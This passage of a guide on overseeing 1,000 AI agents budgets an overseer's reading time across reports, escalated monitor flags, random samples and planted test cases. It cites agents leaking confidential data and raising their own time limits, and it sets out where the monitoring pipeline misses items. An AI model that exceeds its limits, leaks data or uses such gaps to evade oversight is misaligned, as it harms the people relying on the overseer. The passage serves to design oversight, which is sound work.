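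Planted cases are therefore most reliable for comparisons. If recall for the same 100 cases drops from 51 to 35 after an update, something has probably gone wrong, even if neither number matches the recall for real leaks.

### A daily budget for 1,000 agents

Suppose that one overseer can spend four hours a day reading and needs the rest of the working day to investigate and correct problems. The 1,000 agents produce 100,000 items a day. This is one way to divide the 240 minutes:

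| What the overseer reads | Amount | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Merged report, with typed counts, groups by behaviour, minority reports and coverage | About 2,500 words | 10 |
| Raw outputs behind statements in the report | 10 links, 3 minutes each | 30 |
| Escalated items | 20 items, 6 minutes each | 120 |
| Random raw items | 80 items, 1 minute each | 80 |

Nobody has tested this layout, and the reading times are assumptions. Escalated items get half the reading time because the overseer has almost no other way to learn of the data leak. If the monitor flags 1 percent of items, a second stage has to reduce 1,000 flags to 20. That is stricter than Anthropic's second stage, which would leave 50. The monitor should pause the agent as soon as it flags something severe, since the overseer may not see the item for hours. The report should also state how many flagged items the overseer will not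 see.

The program draws the 80 random items from three groups. Sixty come from everything the agents produced, which makes 300 over a five-day week. If the overseer finds no instance of a fault they would have recognised, 300 items are enough to show that it is present in fewer than about 1 percent of items. Showing that it is present in fewer than 1 in 10,000 would take two years of working days. Another ten come from the items included in the typed counts and are used to check the labels. The last ten come from the 980 flags that the second stage dropped. If the leak was among those flags, the overseer has about a 1 percent chance of reading it in this sample, compared with 0.06 percent in the sample of 60.

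The typed counts show that about 40 agents raised their time limits that day. The second grouping puts these cases together, and the overseer opens two or three to look for a common cause. The leak reaches the overseer if the monitor flags it and the second stage ranks it among the top 20.

The builder also plants two test cases a day among the raw outputs, which gives 100 results in ten weeks. If the second stage usually ranks the missing cases just below the top 20, the overseer can spend 30 fewer minutes on random items and use the time to read five more escalated ones. If the monitor never flags the missing cases, more reading will not help, and the builder needs a better monitor. Until there is one, the overseer can remove the agents' access to confidential data.
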